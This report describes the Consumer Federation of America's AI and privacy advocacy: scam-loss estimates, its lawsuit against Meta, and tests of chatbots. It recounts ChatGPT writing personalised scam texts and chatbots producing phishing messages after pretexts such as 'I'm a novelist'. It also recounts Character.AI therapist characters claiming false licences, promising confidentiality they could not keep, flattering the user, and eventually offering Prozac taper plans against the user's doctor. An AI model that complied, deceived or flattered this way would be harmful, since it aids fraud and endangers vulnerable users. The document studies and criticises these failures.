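# The Consumer Federation of America's AI and data privacy program and Ben Winters

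## The organisation, Ben Winters and the consumer law they use

The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) is a Washington, D.C.-based association of US consumer groups. Consumer groups, trade unions and cooperatives founded it in 1968 to press for consumer protection in Congress and before federal agencies. Since October 2024 the lawyer Ben Winters has directed its work on artificial intelligence (AI) and data privacy, which covers scams, chatbots, the trade in personal data and the power of states to regulate AI. Much of this work relies on consumer protection statutes that long predate commercial chatbots.

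### The federation

The Consumer Federation of America's *Our History* (2015), a chapter by its then executive director Stephen Brobeck, traces the group to informal meetings in Washington in 1964. Thirty national organisations sponsored a Consumer Assembly in 1966, and 56 charter members held the first annual meeting in April 1968. Unions and cooperatives supplied most of the income, while the consumer groups were few and mostly run by volunteers. The charter therefore gave unions and other "supporting members" two votes each at the annual meeting, but allowed up to twenty for a consumer group or cooperative that paid at least $200 a year. Eight state groups still left after a dispute over who should run the federation.

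CFA's members are still organisations rather than individual consumers. They include advocacy groups, credit unions, electric and housing cooperatives, labour unions, public power utilities and some state and local consumer protection agencies. Consumer Federation of America's *Annual Report 2025* counts 210 members in 42 states and D.C., while Winters (2025), in *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 1*, gave a figure of more than 250, and Consumer Federation of America's *About CFA* now says "nearly 200". Roughly half of the 35 groups that joined in 2025 were cooperatives, many of them housing cooperatives, so the membership total is a poor guide to how many members work on AI.

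The federation publishes research, lobbies federal and state officials, and runs conferences, public education and a savings campaign called America Saves. It also files briefs in other parties' court cases. In April 2026 it became a plaintiff itself, announcing a class action against Meta, the owner of Facebook, over scam advertisements (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Meta denies the claims and has promised to fight them, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer group sues Meta over alleged failure to curb scam ads*.

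CFA discloses little about who funds its work. In Brobeck's account, most income came from foundation grants, members' contributions and conferences, with some cy-près awards, which are settlement funds that a court directs to a charity. In its 2025 annual report, CFA lists income of $11.57 million and expenses of $4.13 million, without breaking the income down by source or explaining why it was nearly three times spending. CFA names a few project funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts for two housing reports and JPMorgan Chase for a video series about veterans, but none for the AI and privacy work. Grantable's *Consumer Federation of America*, a profile that a data vendor compiled from tax filings, lists 17 grantmakers and $1.1 million in grants for 2020 to 2024. CFA spends about $4 million a year, so these grants account for only a small part of its funding.

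### What the AI and privacy program added

CFA had long worked on privacy. Brobeck counted Susan Grant, its director of consumer protection, among the movement's leading privacy advocates. *Privacy*, an older page on CFA's website, groups the work under identity theft and data security, government surveillance, and privacy in the marketplace. CFA also wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal consumer protection agency outside finance, asking it to ban surveillance advertising, which targets people with data gathered by tracking them. Consumer Action, another consumer group, joined the letter.

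CFA calls 2025 its first full year with a dedicated expert on data privacy and AI harms, and Winters is the only person on the staff list with either subject in his title. According to his CFA staff biography, *Ben Winters*, he also works with the organisation's other specialists, who cover fields such as insurance, housing and banking, to bring privacy and AI into their advocacy.

In that first year Winters testified before a House committee on robocalls and supported technology bills in at least six states. CFA endorsed federal bills, including the AI Civil Rights Act, and published two reports, *The Privacy Tax* and *Scamplified*, the second on scams that use generative AI. It also asked authorities to investigate chatbots that pose as licensed therapists and the image generator in Grok, Elon Musk's AI product. CFA's annual report credits these complaints with leading to confirmed investigations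 in several states, though the states may have had other reasons to open them. With the nonprofits Reset Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), CFA started Tech Watch, which offers tools to the overstretched offices of state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who can usually sue companies under state consumer law.

### What Winters brought from EPIC

Winters studied law at Cardozo in New York. He was senior counsel at EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group in Washington, where he led the project on AI and human rights. He then worked briefly in the policy section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, on automated systems that contribute to civil rights violations and on the division's tasks under the October 2023 executive order on AI. He also teaches law as an adjunct at the University of the District of Columbia.

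One EPIC case shows the method he later used at CFA. In February 2020, EPIC (2020) complained to the FTC that Airbnb secretly scored its customers for "trustworthiness". The factors included a customer's social media posts, negative language in their online writing, and their associates' scores. EPIC took these factors from a patent, which is weaker evidence than the working system itself. EPIC alleged unfair and deceptive practices and violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on the files companies use to judge people.

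In 2022, Airbnb announced a second algorithm, to block guests it considered likely to throw a party. Davisson and Winters, in *Supplemental Letter*, asked the FTC to investigate that one as well. According to EPIC (2022), Airbnb had not disclosed the system's logic or the full range of factors it used, and had not shown that it was accurate or fair. The letter proposed that Airbnb publish complete information about the factors and logic, and submit such systems to independent, published tests of accuracy and civil rights effects before using them. EPIC could not force Airbnb to respond, so it could only give the FTC a legal theory and some evidence and hope that the agency would act. CFA's later requests for investigations of chatbots have the same limitation.

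EPIC's study of automated decisions by the government of Washington, D.C., *Screened & Scored in the District of Columbia*, also relied on disclosure. Digital Government Hub, which lists the study among Winters's publications, says the research took 14 months and more than 20 public records requests. It identified at least 29 systems, in areas such as housing, criminal justice and public benefits. Residents had no simple way to learn that these systems existed. Public records requests apply only to public bodies, so people scored by a private company have no equivalent, which is one practical argument for the disclosure laws that Winters now promotes.

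Winters set out his outlook from those years most fully in his introduction to a long paper on generative AI, which he also helped to edit. *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023) appeared six months after the release of ChatGPT. Winters argued that the new technology caused familiar harms, that self-regulation had failed, and that companies should have to "show their work". He described existential risk from AI as speculative and long-term, and asked lawmakers to focus on disclosure, stronger consumer agencies, and bans on high-risk uses.

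Several of the paper's proposals reappear in CFA's program. Fergusson and colleagues urged regulators to keep using existing law on unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies. They also wanted businesses that use AI output to share responsibility for the harm with the businesses behind the tools that generate it. Their chapter on scams traced the chain of suppliers involved in scam calls. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information about people who are usually not their customers, provide lists of targets. A text generator writes the script, a synthetic voice reads it, and automatic diallers place the calls. CFA later called such a chain the "scam stack".

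### The newsletter

In January 2025 Winters started an email newsletter on state AI and privacy policy, which he planned to send every two weeks. In the first issue he listed his priorities for the year: restrictions on data brokers; privacy laws based on data minimisation, the rule that a company may collect only what it needs; disclosure of AI's environmental impact; better laws on fake or non-consensual images, video and audio; and transparency about all automated systems.

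The rest of the issue showed why someone might want such a newsletter. Twenty states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, many of which Winters considered friendly to industry, but only Colorado had a comprehensive AI law. Both parties were introducing new bills. Winters, who defends the right of states to legislate, conceded that the result was "a bit of a muddy patchwork with varying quality". CFA also used the newsletter for its lobbying. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 3* (2025) reported on a Virginia bill to ban the sale of precise location data, and on a letter about it from CFA and eight other groups. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #5* (2025), dated March 26, was about two weeks behind schedule.

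### Unfair and deceptive practices

Much of this work relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, each with its own test.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that a company intended to mislead.

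A practice can be unfair without a false statement. Under a test that Congress added to the statute in 1994, the practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its finding. This limit weakens the part of the Airbnb complaint in which EPIC cited the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, because such principles can support a showing of injury but cannot replace it.

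Three kinds of plaintiff can enforce rules of this type:

- **The FTC** can investigate, issue orders and ask a court to stop a practice. Refunds are harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to win money directly in court does not authorise such awards.
- **State attorneys general** enforce their own states' consumer statutes, most of which resemble Section 5. They do not need the FTC's permission.
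- **Private plaintiffs** cannot sue under the FTC Act. Most state consumer laws do contain a private right of action, a provision that lets an injured person sue without waiting for an agency. Some require proof of lost money or property, while others offer statutory damages, a fixed sum that a plaintiff can recover without proving the amount of the loss.

The District of Columbia's Consumer Protection Procedures Act goes further than most such laws by allowing a nonprofit to seek an injunction against an unlawful trade practice. The Consumer Federation of America invoked that provision against Meta.

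### A chatbot with a false licence

Suppose a company sells a subscription to a chatbot that tells users it is a licensed psychologist. Someone could challenge this without a new AI law. The chatbot's statement is false, a reasonable user could believe it, and a licence matters to anyone choosing a therapist, so the case for deception is strong. An unfairness claim would need more evidence, such as users being harmed because they delayed proper treatment. An attorney general could bring either claim in a state whose law covers both, and a subscriber might sue to recover the fee.

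The case is harder if the company has put a notice on the screen that the character is fictional, because a court would then have to decide what impression a reasonable user took from the notice and the chatbot's answers together. It is also harder if a user created the "psychologist" on a platform that hosts thousands of characters. The platform would probably invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Fergusson and colleagues argued that a company loses this protection when its tool materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, but may keep it when the tool merely repeats what a user typed. A chatbot that invents its own licence number is close to the first situation, and one that recites a user's script is nearer the second. Fergusson and colleagues were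 writing as advocates, though they acknowledged that courts decide the matter claim by claim.

A plaintiff might also sue a supplier under the theory of means and instrumentalities, which holds that a company breaks consumer law by giving others the tools to deceive. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Supreme Court upheld an order against a manufacturer that sold misleadingly labelled underwear to retailers, who understood the labels although shoppers did not. The theory fits a supplier that sells a ready-made "licensed therapist" character for other businesses to deploy. It fits a general language model much less well because, like a word processor, the model has many lawful uses and its developer may know nothing of the false claim.

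Even a complete victory might change little for users, because the company could delete the word "licensed" and keep selling the same chatbot. A deception case corrects what a seller claims about a product, and usually comes after the harm. It does not by itself set a safety standard or require tests before release. These limits are a reason to write new rules, such as the model chatbot bill that CFA has since backed.

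### Preemption

New state rules are subject to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can choose how far preemption goes. It can set a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, or make the federal rule the only one, displacing even stricter state laws.

Consumer Reports (2025), the product-testing and advocacy organisation, told a House working group on privacy that broad preemption "would undo years of progress" in the states and hamper their response to emerging threats. It is an ally of CFA, not an independent source. It helped found the federation under its earlier name, Consumers Union, and one of its directors sits on CFA's board. Supporters of a single federal rule argue that companies operating nationwide would otherwise have to follow dozens of different laws, and Winters's own description of the patchwork gives that argument some support.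 A single rule could also give consumers in states without a privacy law rights that they now lack. A federal floor would give them the same rights without cancelling stronger state laws, but companies would still face most of the variation they complain about.

The wording of a preemption clause could determine whether an attorney general can bring an ordinary deception case over the chatbot with the false licence. A clause that displaced only state laws written specifically for AI would leave that case intact, but one that covered any state action affecting AI systems might block it.

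## Scams that use generative AI: loss estimates, product tests and legal claims

Scammers can use generative AI to write text messages, imitate the voice of a victim's relative and produce videos of celebrities promoting fake investments. CFA argues that the companies selling these tools, and other businesses scammers rely on, should have a legal duty to make fraud harder. Winters made this argument in *Scamplified* in May 2025 and again in July 2026 in *The AI Deception Machine*, his written testimony to the Senate Committee on Aging.

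### The scam stack

Winters argues in *Scamplified* that AI companies decide which requests their products refuse, and that most of them refuse too few, though he does not blame them for the existence of scams. OpenAI's usage policies told people not to use its output to defraud others, a rule he dismissed as "just a pinky promise".

AI companies are only one link in the scam stack, however, and CFA wants something different from each part of it:

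- Data brokers sell the personal details that let a scammer pick out, for example, older people with health worries. CFA wants a privacy law that restricts these sales and lets people sue.
- AI companies supply the words, voices, pictures and video. CFA wants them to monitor misuse, disclose their safeguards and check for consent before copying a real person's voice or face. Winters has also asked Congress to deny them Section 230 protection for what their systems generate.
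- Mass-texting services, robocallers, email services and advertising platforms deliver the message. CFA asks for stronger robocall rules, and for platforms to verify who their advertisers are.
- Banks, payment apps and cryptocurrency services move the money. CFA wants banks to be able to hold a suspicious transfer for a short time.
- Phone, email and social media companies control most of the buttons for reporting a scam. CFA wants a single click to send the report to the authorities as well.

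AI also helps the people scammers target. According to OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, users send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check for scams. This figure doesn't measure how many frauds were prevented, and OpenAI has an interest in publicising it. Winters accepts that AI is useful in preventing scams and says he wants rules that leave room for that use.

### The ChatGPT test

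For *Scamplified*, Winters asked ChatGPT to write a common type of scam text, an urgent request for a bitcoin transfer, in versions personalised with common US cities. When the chatbot returned only "Sarah in New York", he asked for something more realistic. ChatGPT then wrote 30 messages with common first names and the names of real hospitals in those cities, and later expanded the set to 100. In his testimony, Winters added that ChatGPT had complied even when the target was someone with suspected dementia.

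This was a demonstration by one person. Winters gave no refusal rate, did not run the same requests on other chatbots, and did not test whether the messages would fool anyone. OpenAI has since replaced the models that ChatGPT used in May 2025, so the result is a poor guide to the current product.

Reuters got similar results a few months later. Every chatbot it tested wrote phishing messages after mild persuasion, such as a claim that the user was a novelist or was researching phishing, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Fred Heiding, a researcher who worked with Reuters, had earlier found that ChatGPT's phishing emails got university students to click on a link about as often as human-written ones did. His study is more useful evidence on whether such messages work, although it also concerns older models.

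### From $20.9 billion to $148.2 billion

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. In the July 2026 update of *The Scam Economy* (2026), CFA multiplies those losses by 7.1 and estimates the true cost at $148.2 billion.

The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which 14% of financial fraud victims said they had reported the fraud to the police. If only 14% of losses reach the authorities, the true total is about 7.1 times the reported one (1 ÷ 0.14). CFA used the same rate for 2024 in the first edition of *The Scam Economy* (2026), dividing $16.6 billion by 0.14 to get $119 billion. The increase between the two estimates therefore reflects only the 25.8% rise in reported losses, not new information about unreported fraud.

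The weakest step is using the survey's reporting rate, which counts victims, to estimate dollars lost. Someone who has lost $200,000 is probably more likely to go to the police than someone who has lost $50. In that case, more than 14% of the money appears in official reports, and the multiplier is too high. CFA acknowledges the problem and says that no reliable national estimate of the difference exists. The survey also covered individuals, while the FBI total includes business losses and crimes such as ransomware. The multiplier may also be too low in one respect, because victims who call the local police do not necessarily file a complaint with the FBI.

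The result changes a great deal with the reporting rate. The table applies several rates that CFA cites to the FBI's 2025 total.

| Share of victims who report | Origin of the figure | Implied losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | Pew Research Center survey, 2025, of people who lost money to an online scam or attack | $80 billion |
| 14% | Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, 2017 | $149 billion ($148.2 billion with CFA's rounded multiplier) |
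| 10–12% | 2018 estimate by an IC3 official | $174–209 billion |
| 4–5% | "Some academic and survey analyses" | $418–522 billion |

Winters told the Senate committee that the true cost was between 7 and 25 times the reported losses. A multiplier of 25 corresponds to a reporting rate of 4%, but Pew's rate of 26% implies a multiplier below four, and CFA also cites a Stanford review that put reporting at 20% to 50%. CFA calls its 2024 estimate a floor, yet Winters's testimony gives 2025 losses as "up to" $148.2 billion, which would make the same calculation a ceiling. Given the range of reporting rates, the result looks more like a middling estimate with very wide margins than either.

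The headline number also covers more than scams. The FBI classed $17.69 billion of the 2025 losses as cyber-enabled fraud, the category closest to what most people mean by an online scam. Applying CFA's method to that figure gives $125.6 billion. Others drop these distinctions when they repeat the estimate. Consumer Reports' *Scams and Platforms* (2026), for instance, gives the $119 billion as the amount consumers lose to online scams.

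CFA based its average of $1,009 per household on the state-by-state tables, which account for only $18.87 billion of the reported losses. It multiplied this amount by 7.1, which gives $134.0 billion, and divided by 132.7 million households, a count from the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Dividing the full $148.2 billion by the same number of households would give about $1,117. Both averages include money that businesses lost.

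### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Winters told the committee that scam losses "have absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dated to the end of 2023. ChatGPT had in fact appeared a year earlier, in November 2022. With either date, the FBI figures he used give little support to the claim:

| Year | Reported losses | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
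| 2019 | $3.5 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 97% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 81% |
| 2025 | $20.87 billion | 67% |

Losses grew by more dollars in each period, but the growth rate fell. Losses were already doubling every two years before chatbots were widely available. This does not rule out an effect from AI, since growth might have slowed further without it. Reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward and on other changes in how scammers operate. For example, over half of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency.

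Winters argues that the types of scam now rising are ones that AI makes easy. The loss figures partly support this. Reported losses to government impersonation almost doubled in 2025, and losses to tech support scams rose by 46%. But losses to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, rose by only 10%, although AI should help with that kind of fraud too. Some of the most striking deepfake cases in *Scamplified* are business email compromise.

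More direct evidence comes from the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints, which recorded 22,364 in 2025, about 2% of all complaints. Reported losses were $893 million, about 4% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because many victims cannot tell whether a message or voice was synthetic. But even if the true share were five times as high, AI would have been involved in only about a fifth of losses, and some of those scams would have worked without it. In its July announcement, CFA multiplied the $893 million by 7.1 and said AI-enabled fraud had "added another $6.3 billion" (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), but the $148.2 billion already includes that amount.

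Winters also cites a Columbia University finding that AI now writes about half of spam email, and a Boston Consulting Group forecast that AI will cut the cost of running a scam by 90% or more. Much spam is not fraud, though, and the consulting firm's figure is a prediction. Individual cases are better evidence of what the technology can do. An employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. This fraud would have been very hard to stage without AI, but a handful of such cases cannot explain a national trend.

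### The lawsuit against Meta

CFA sued Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia on April 21, 2026, for itself and a proposed class of users. According to PPC Land's *Consumer group sues Meta over scam ads that fund billions in revenue* (2026), the class would include every District resident who had a Facebook account within the limitation period. Members therefore need not have fallen for a scam. CFA is asking for damages, Meta's illegal profits and an injunction.

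CFA's main allegation against Meta is deception. CBS News' *Meta failed to protect social media users from scam ads, lawsuit alleges* reported that CFA accuses the company of playing down the scale of fraud on its apps while charging risky advertisers more instead of blocking them. Reuters had described this pricing in November 2025, after seeing internal Meta documents. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. It banned an advertiser only when its systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud. Meta says the true revenue figure is lower but has not published one. Winters overstated the finding when he told the Senate that Meta makes 10% of its revenue "on known scam ads alone", because the figure was a projection that also covered banned goods.

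CFA has a good reason to argue that Meta misled users about its own safeguards. If CFA argued only that Meta should have removed certain advertisements, Section 230 would be an obvious defence, because other people supplied them. A claim about Meta's own statements has a better chance of surviving that defence.

In June, Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the court lacks jurisdiction and that CFA has not stated a valid claim. Winters says Meta relies partly on Section 230 but mainly on its terms of service, which Meta says prevent CFA from suing in this court or over these decisions. He objects that users accept the terms by ticking a tiny box, and that Meta can change them at any time. CFA filed its opposition in July, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026), and the court does not appear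 to have ruled since.

Results in similar cases have been mixed. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reported that a federal judge dismissed a suit against Meta over fraudulent property advertisements in June 2026. In *Bouck and Suddeth v. Meta*, the court was less willing to apply Section 230 because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's own AI had generated the advertisements' images and text. The plaintiffs still lost, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). If other courts follow that reasoning, platforms that offer AI tools to advertisers will have less protection than those that only display what advertisers send them.

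Meta also has a defence against the charge of deception. In a separate case before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, it argued that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping misleading content from every user, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). To overcome a similar defence, CFA would need to identify statements about safety specific enough to mislead a reasonable user. Santa Clara County in California and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands have also sued Meta over scam advertisements.

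### The complaint about Speechify

On July 27, 2026, the day Winters submitted his testimony, CFA asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, a text-to-speech company that also offers voice cloning. Speechify was one of six companies whose cloning products Consumer Reports assessed in 2025. Most of the six lacked basic safeguards, such as a check that the person whose voice would be cloned had consented. Winters told the senators that CFA's own investigation had found that Speechify's tool was still "an easy vector for abuse".

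If regulators take up the request, they will have to account for voice cloning's lawful uses, including by people who are losing their speech. An unfairness claim looks strong on one point, because people can't reasonably prevent a stranger from copying their voice from an online video. It would be harder to show that clones made with Speechify had caused substantial injury, since victims rarely know which product a scammer used. The FTC may also be unreceptive, because it withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews.

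### Remedies and objections

Existing law can already punish data brokers that knowingly help criminals. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon, which had sold lists of vulnerable older people to scammers, agreed to pay $127.5 million to victims who had already lost money. The data minimisation rule that CFA favours would go further by preventing companies from collecting or selling much of this information in the first place. This would make targeted scams harder, but would do little about the fake toll and parcel messages that scammers send to huge numbers of people at random.

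Winters also wants Congress to require authentication and consent before a company lets customers clone a real person's voice or create realistic images of that person. Criminals could switch to software they run themselves. Winters conceded in *Scamplified* that people can build tools with no moderation, which are harder to track and regulate, but pointed out that the most widely used products come from companies. A consent rule would probably stop casual fraudsters more often than organised gangs.

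CFA supports short holds on suspicious transfers so that banks can examine them before the money is gone. The House Financial Services Committee approved a bill on such holds, the STOP Act, 51 to 0. Holds can also tie up honest customers' money, so CFA wants account holders to get a decision by the end of the next business day. Winters told the committee that the FBI's recovery team can freeze roughly half of the money at risk in cases that reach it quickly, but only 642 of more than 201,000 elder-fraud complaints in 2025 reached its freeze process.

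The most contested proposals concern advertising platforms. In February 2026, Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced the SCAM Act, which would make platforms verify their advertisers and act against fraudulent advertisements. CFA supports the bill, and in September 2026 it produced its own model bill, the SAFE Platforms Act. CFA has compared identity checks for advertisers to the "know your customer" rules that banks follow.

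Consumer Reports, which also supports the SCAM Act, thinks duties of this kind can avoid Section 230 because a platform would be liable for failing to do the checks the statute requires, not for what an advertiser said. The argument is plausible for identity checks, which a platform can do without reading the advertisement. It is weaker for a duty to monitor content, which a court might see as part of a publisher's job.

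There are also practical objections. Scammers can use stolen identities or take over honest advertisers' accounts, and small businesses would face more paperwork. Platforms that fear liability may also reject lawful advertisements, particularly for financial and health products. Lowering Meta's 95% threshold would remove more scams but also more legitimate businesses. However, instead of banning an advertiser, a platform could pause a suspicious campaign while it checks who is paying, which would be easier to defend than charging the advertiser more. Consumer Reports accepts that Meta cannot stop every fraudulent advertisement and asks for "basic steps to prevent abuse". This is a much lighter burden than strict liability, under which a platform would pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

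## Chatbots: tests, complaints and a model law

Character.AI is a website and app where people create chatbot characters for others to talk to. Many are celebrities or fictional figures, but some of the most popular present themselves as therapists. CFA has tested several of these therapist chatbots and complained about them to regulators. It also helped write a model bill, for lawmakers to adapt, that would cover chatbots of every kind.

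### Five conversations about antidepressants

*No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes long conversations with five Character.AI characters, four playing therapists and one playing a psychiatrist. Ellen Hengesbach works for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that produced the study with CFA. The characters were among the most used of their kind, with 1.3 million to 7.3 million interactions each.

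One researcher played the same fictional adult in every conversation. This person had anxiety and depression, had recently switched from Lexapro to Prozac, and was unhappy with both the drug and the psychiatrist. The researcher used a free account and the default model, and held one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character.

Two of the five eventually wrote plans for coming off Prozac. When the user first wondered about stopping, at message 48, the character labelled Therapist 1 was cautious and asked about side effects and whether the user's doctor knew. By about message 64 it was praising the decision to stop as brave. A few messages later it warned of withdrawal symptoms and recommended a slow taper under a doctor's guidance. Around message 97 it supplied a taper plan itself, and when the user mentioned that the user's psychiatrist favoured the drug, it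 replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character was still urging the user to consult a doctor at about message 92, but by about message 149 it was offering to talk through a taper.

Hengesbach and Winters conclude that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. They cite OpenAI, which said in August 2025 that its own safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long exchanges. But the user in their test also became more determined, moving from a vague thought about stopping to a firm decision, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of pressure. Therapist 1's brief return to caution also doesn't fit a steady decline. Sending the later messages at the start of a new conversation would have helped to show which explanation was right. Either way, the result could be just as dangerous for a real patient who has already decided to stop.

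All five characters also showed sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. Some of the examples are ordinary sympathy that a human therapist might also offer. The more worrying ones added criticisms that the user had not made. For example, when the user said they had liked themselves better before the medication, Therapist 1 answered that the drugs had taken some of the user's soul.

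The privacy finding is clearer. All five characters promised confidentiality when asked whether they would share what the user told them. But Character.AI's terms let the company distribute and commercialise what users write, and Hengesbach and Winters found no way to opt out of having conversations used for training. The company also sent emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message" to bring the user back.

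Five conversations cannot show how often any of this happens, especially since chatbots can answer the same message differently each time. The researcher also tested no other platform for comparison. Hengesbach and Winters say they did not attempt a comprehensive review. They also acknowledge a study in which users of a chatbot designed for therapy reported less anxiety and depression, though that chatbot was trained on current best practice in therapy, unlike the general-purpose systems most people use.

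### The 2025 complaint

CFA and 21 other groups had already asked the FTC, and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and D.C., to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a similar service. In their request, filed on June 12, 2025 (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), they alleged false claims about licences and experience, false promises of confidentiality, inadequate warnings, and breaches of the platforms' own terms of use.

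The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) describes tests of the most popular therapy characters on Meta's service and Character.AI. The Meta character claimed to hold licences in D.C., New York, Maryland and then 33 other jurisdictions, and linked to a verification page that did not exist. The Character.AI character, which had more than 46 million interactions, claimed two professional credentials but said its code of ethics prevented it from revealing a licence number.

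The most useful test for a court involved a "trauma therapist" character that CFA created and described as unlicensed. The chatbot still told a user that it had a North Carolina licence and gave a number for it. Character.AI could hardly blame the character's creator for that claim, so its defence under Section 230 would be weaker. The company has a better argument about two of the characters in the 2026 test, because users had publicly described them as a licensed therapist and a trained psychiatrist.

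### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a "Doctor of psychiatry". He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that, as a doctor, it could judge whether medication might help. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

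Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act instead of the consumer law that CFA had emphasised. The Act lets the state medical board seek an injunction without showing individual harm, which is one of the harder parts of an unfairness claim. However, an injunction would not compensate users.

Governor Josh Shapiro's administration attributes the case to an investigation by the Department of State's AI task force, and its announcement does not credit CFA. In its statement, Consumer Federation of America (2026) mentioned the 2025 complaint and said it hoped the suit would be the first of many. The complaint may have drawn attention to the problem, but the timing alone doesn't show that it led to the case.

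Character.AI's most obvious defence is that it warns users. When Hengesbach and Winters tested the site, a notice at the start of a therapist chat said that the character was not a real person or a licensed professional, but the notice disappeared once the conversation began. A permanent line below the text box told users to treat everything as fiction. The company could argue that Emilie was role-play and that users knew it, but that argument is weaker when a user asks directly about a licence and the chatbot gives a licence number.

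The court does not appear to have ruled, and Character.AI may not survive long enough for a ruling to matter. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* identified Disney as the buyer. On November 4, the bankruptcy court approved rules for bidding, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and Character.AI says it will close the platform if no suitable buyer comes forward. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania can probably continue its case.

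The false promises of confidentiality also matter in the sale, because Character.AI holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships that a buyer might want. In *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that a group of states had asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale.

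### The People-First Chatbot Bill

An injunction against Character.AI would not affect its competitors. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the news organisation Spotlight PA got chatbots on five websites to claim to hold Pennsylvania medical licences.

CFA, EPIC and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, published a model law in January 2026 and revised it in June. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation. It makes no exception for small companies, customer service or characters in games. A provider is anyone who creates, distributes or offers a chatbot, so the bill would apply to both an airline that puts a help bot on its website and the developer that built the bot.

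Under Section 2, which covers privacy, a provider could not sell a person's chats or use them to select or personalise advertisements. The bill has no exception for mergers or bankruptcies, so it might stop a company in Character.AI's position from selling conversations along with its other assets. Training on a minor's chats would be illegal, and training on an adult's would require specific consent, which a provider could not obtain through general terms of use. The June text also limits emotional profiling, which means using someone's data to infer their feelings or vulnerabilities. A provider could do this only as far as needed to meet an express request, or to protect users' safety.

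Section 3 would bar chatbots from implying that their output comes from, or is equivalent to the work of, a licensed professional such as a doctor or lawyer, and from claiming that chats are confidential. Providers would have to show users a notice that they are talking to a chatbot before its first message, every hour after that, and whenever they ask whether it is a real person.

Section 4, on safety, changed most between the two versions:

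| Provision | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of profiling restricted | Personality and behaviour | Emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities |
| Maximum storage of chats, with legal exceptions | 10 years | 5 years |
| Data users can obtain | Their chats | Their chats and personal data |
| Risks to assess | Harms to users, as defined by state rules | Death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use |
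| Publication of safety information | Monthly | At least quarterly |
| Duty to reduce risks | For all users, as state rules require | For minors: disable features that create an unreasonable risk |

The June version gives minors more definite protection but drops the January version's general duty to reduce risks for adults. Section 4 would now require the provider to assess and publish the risks to an adult like the Prozac user in CFA's own test, but not to change the product. The bill's drafters still describe it as protecting all users, which is true of its rules on privacy, notices and liability.

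Under Section 7, a provider would be strictly liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot. This provision is the most likely to help an adult who followed a chatbot's taper plan and became ill. The bill also declares chatbots to be products, which would settle an argument companies have raised in existing lawsuits.

### An example of damages

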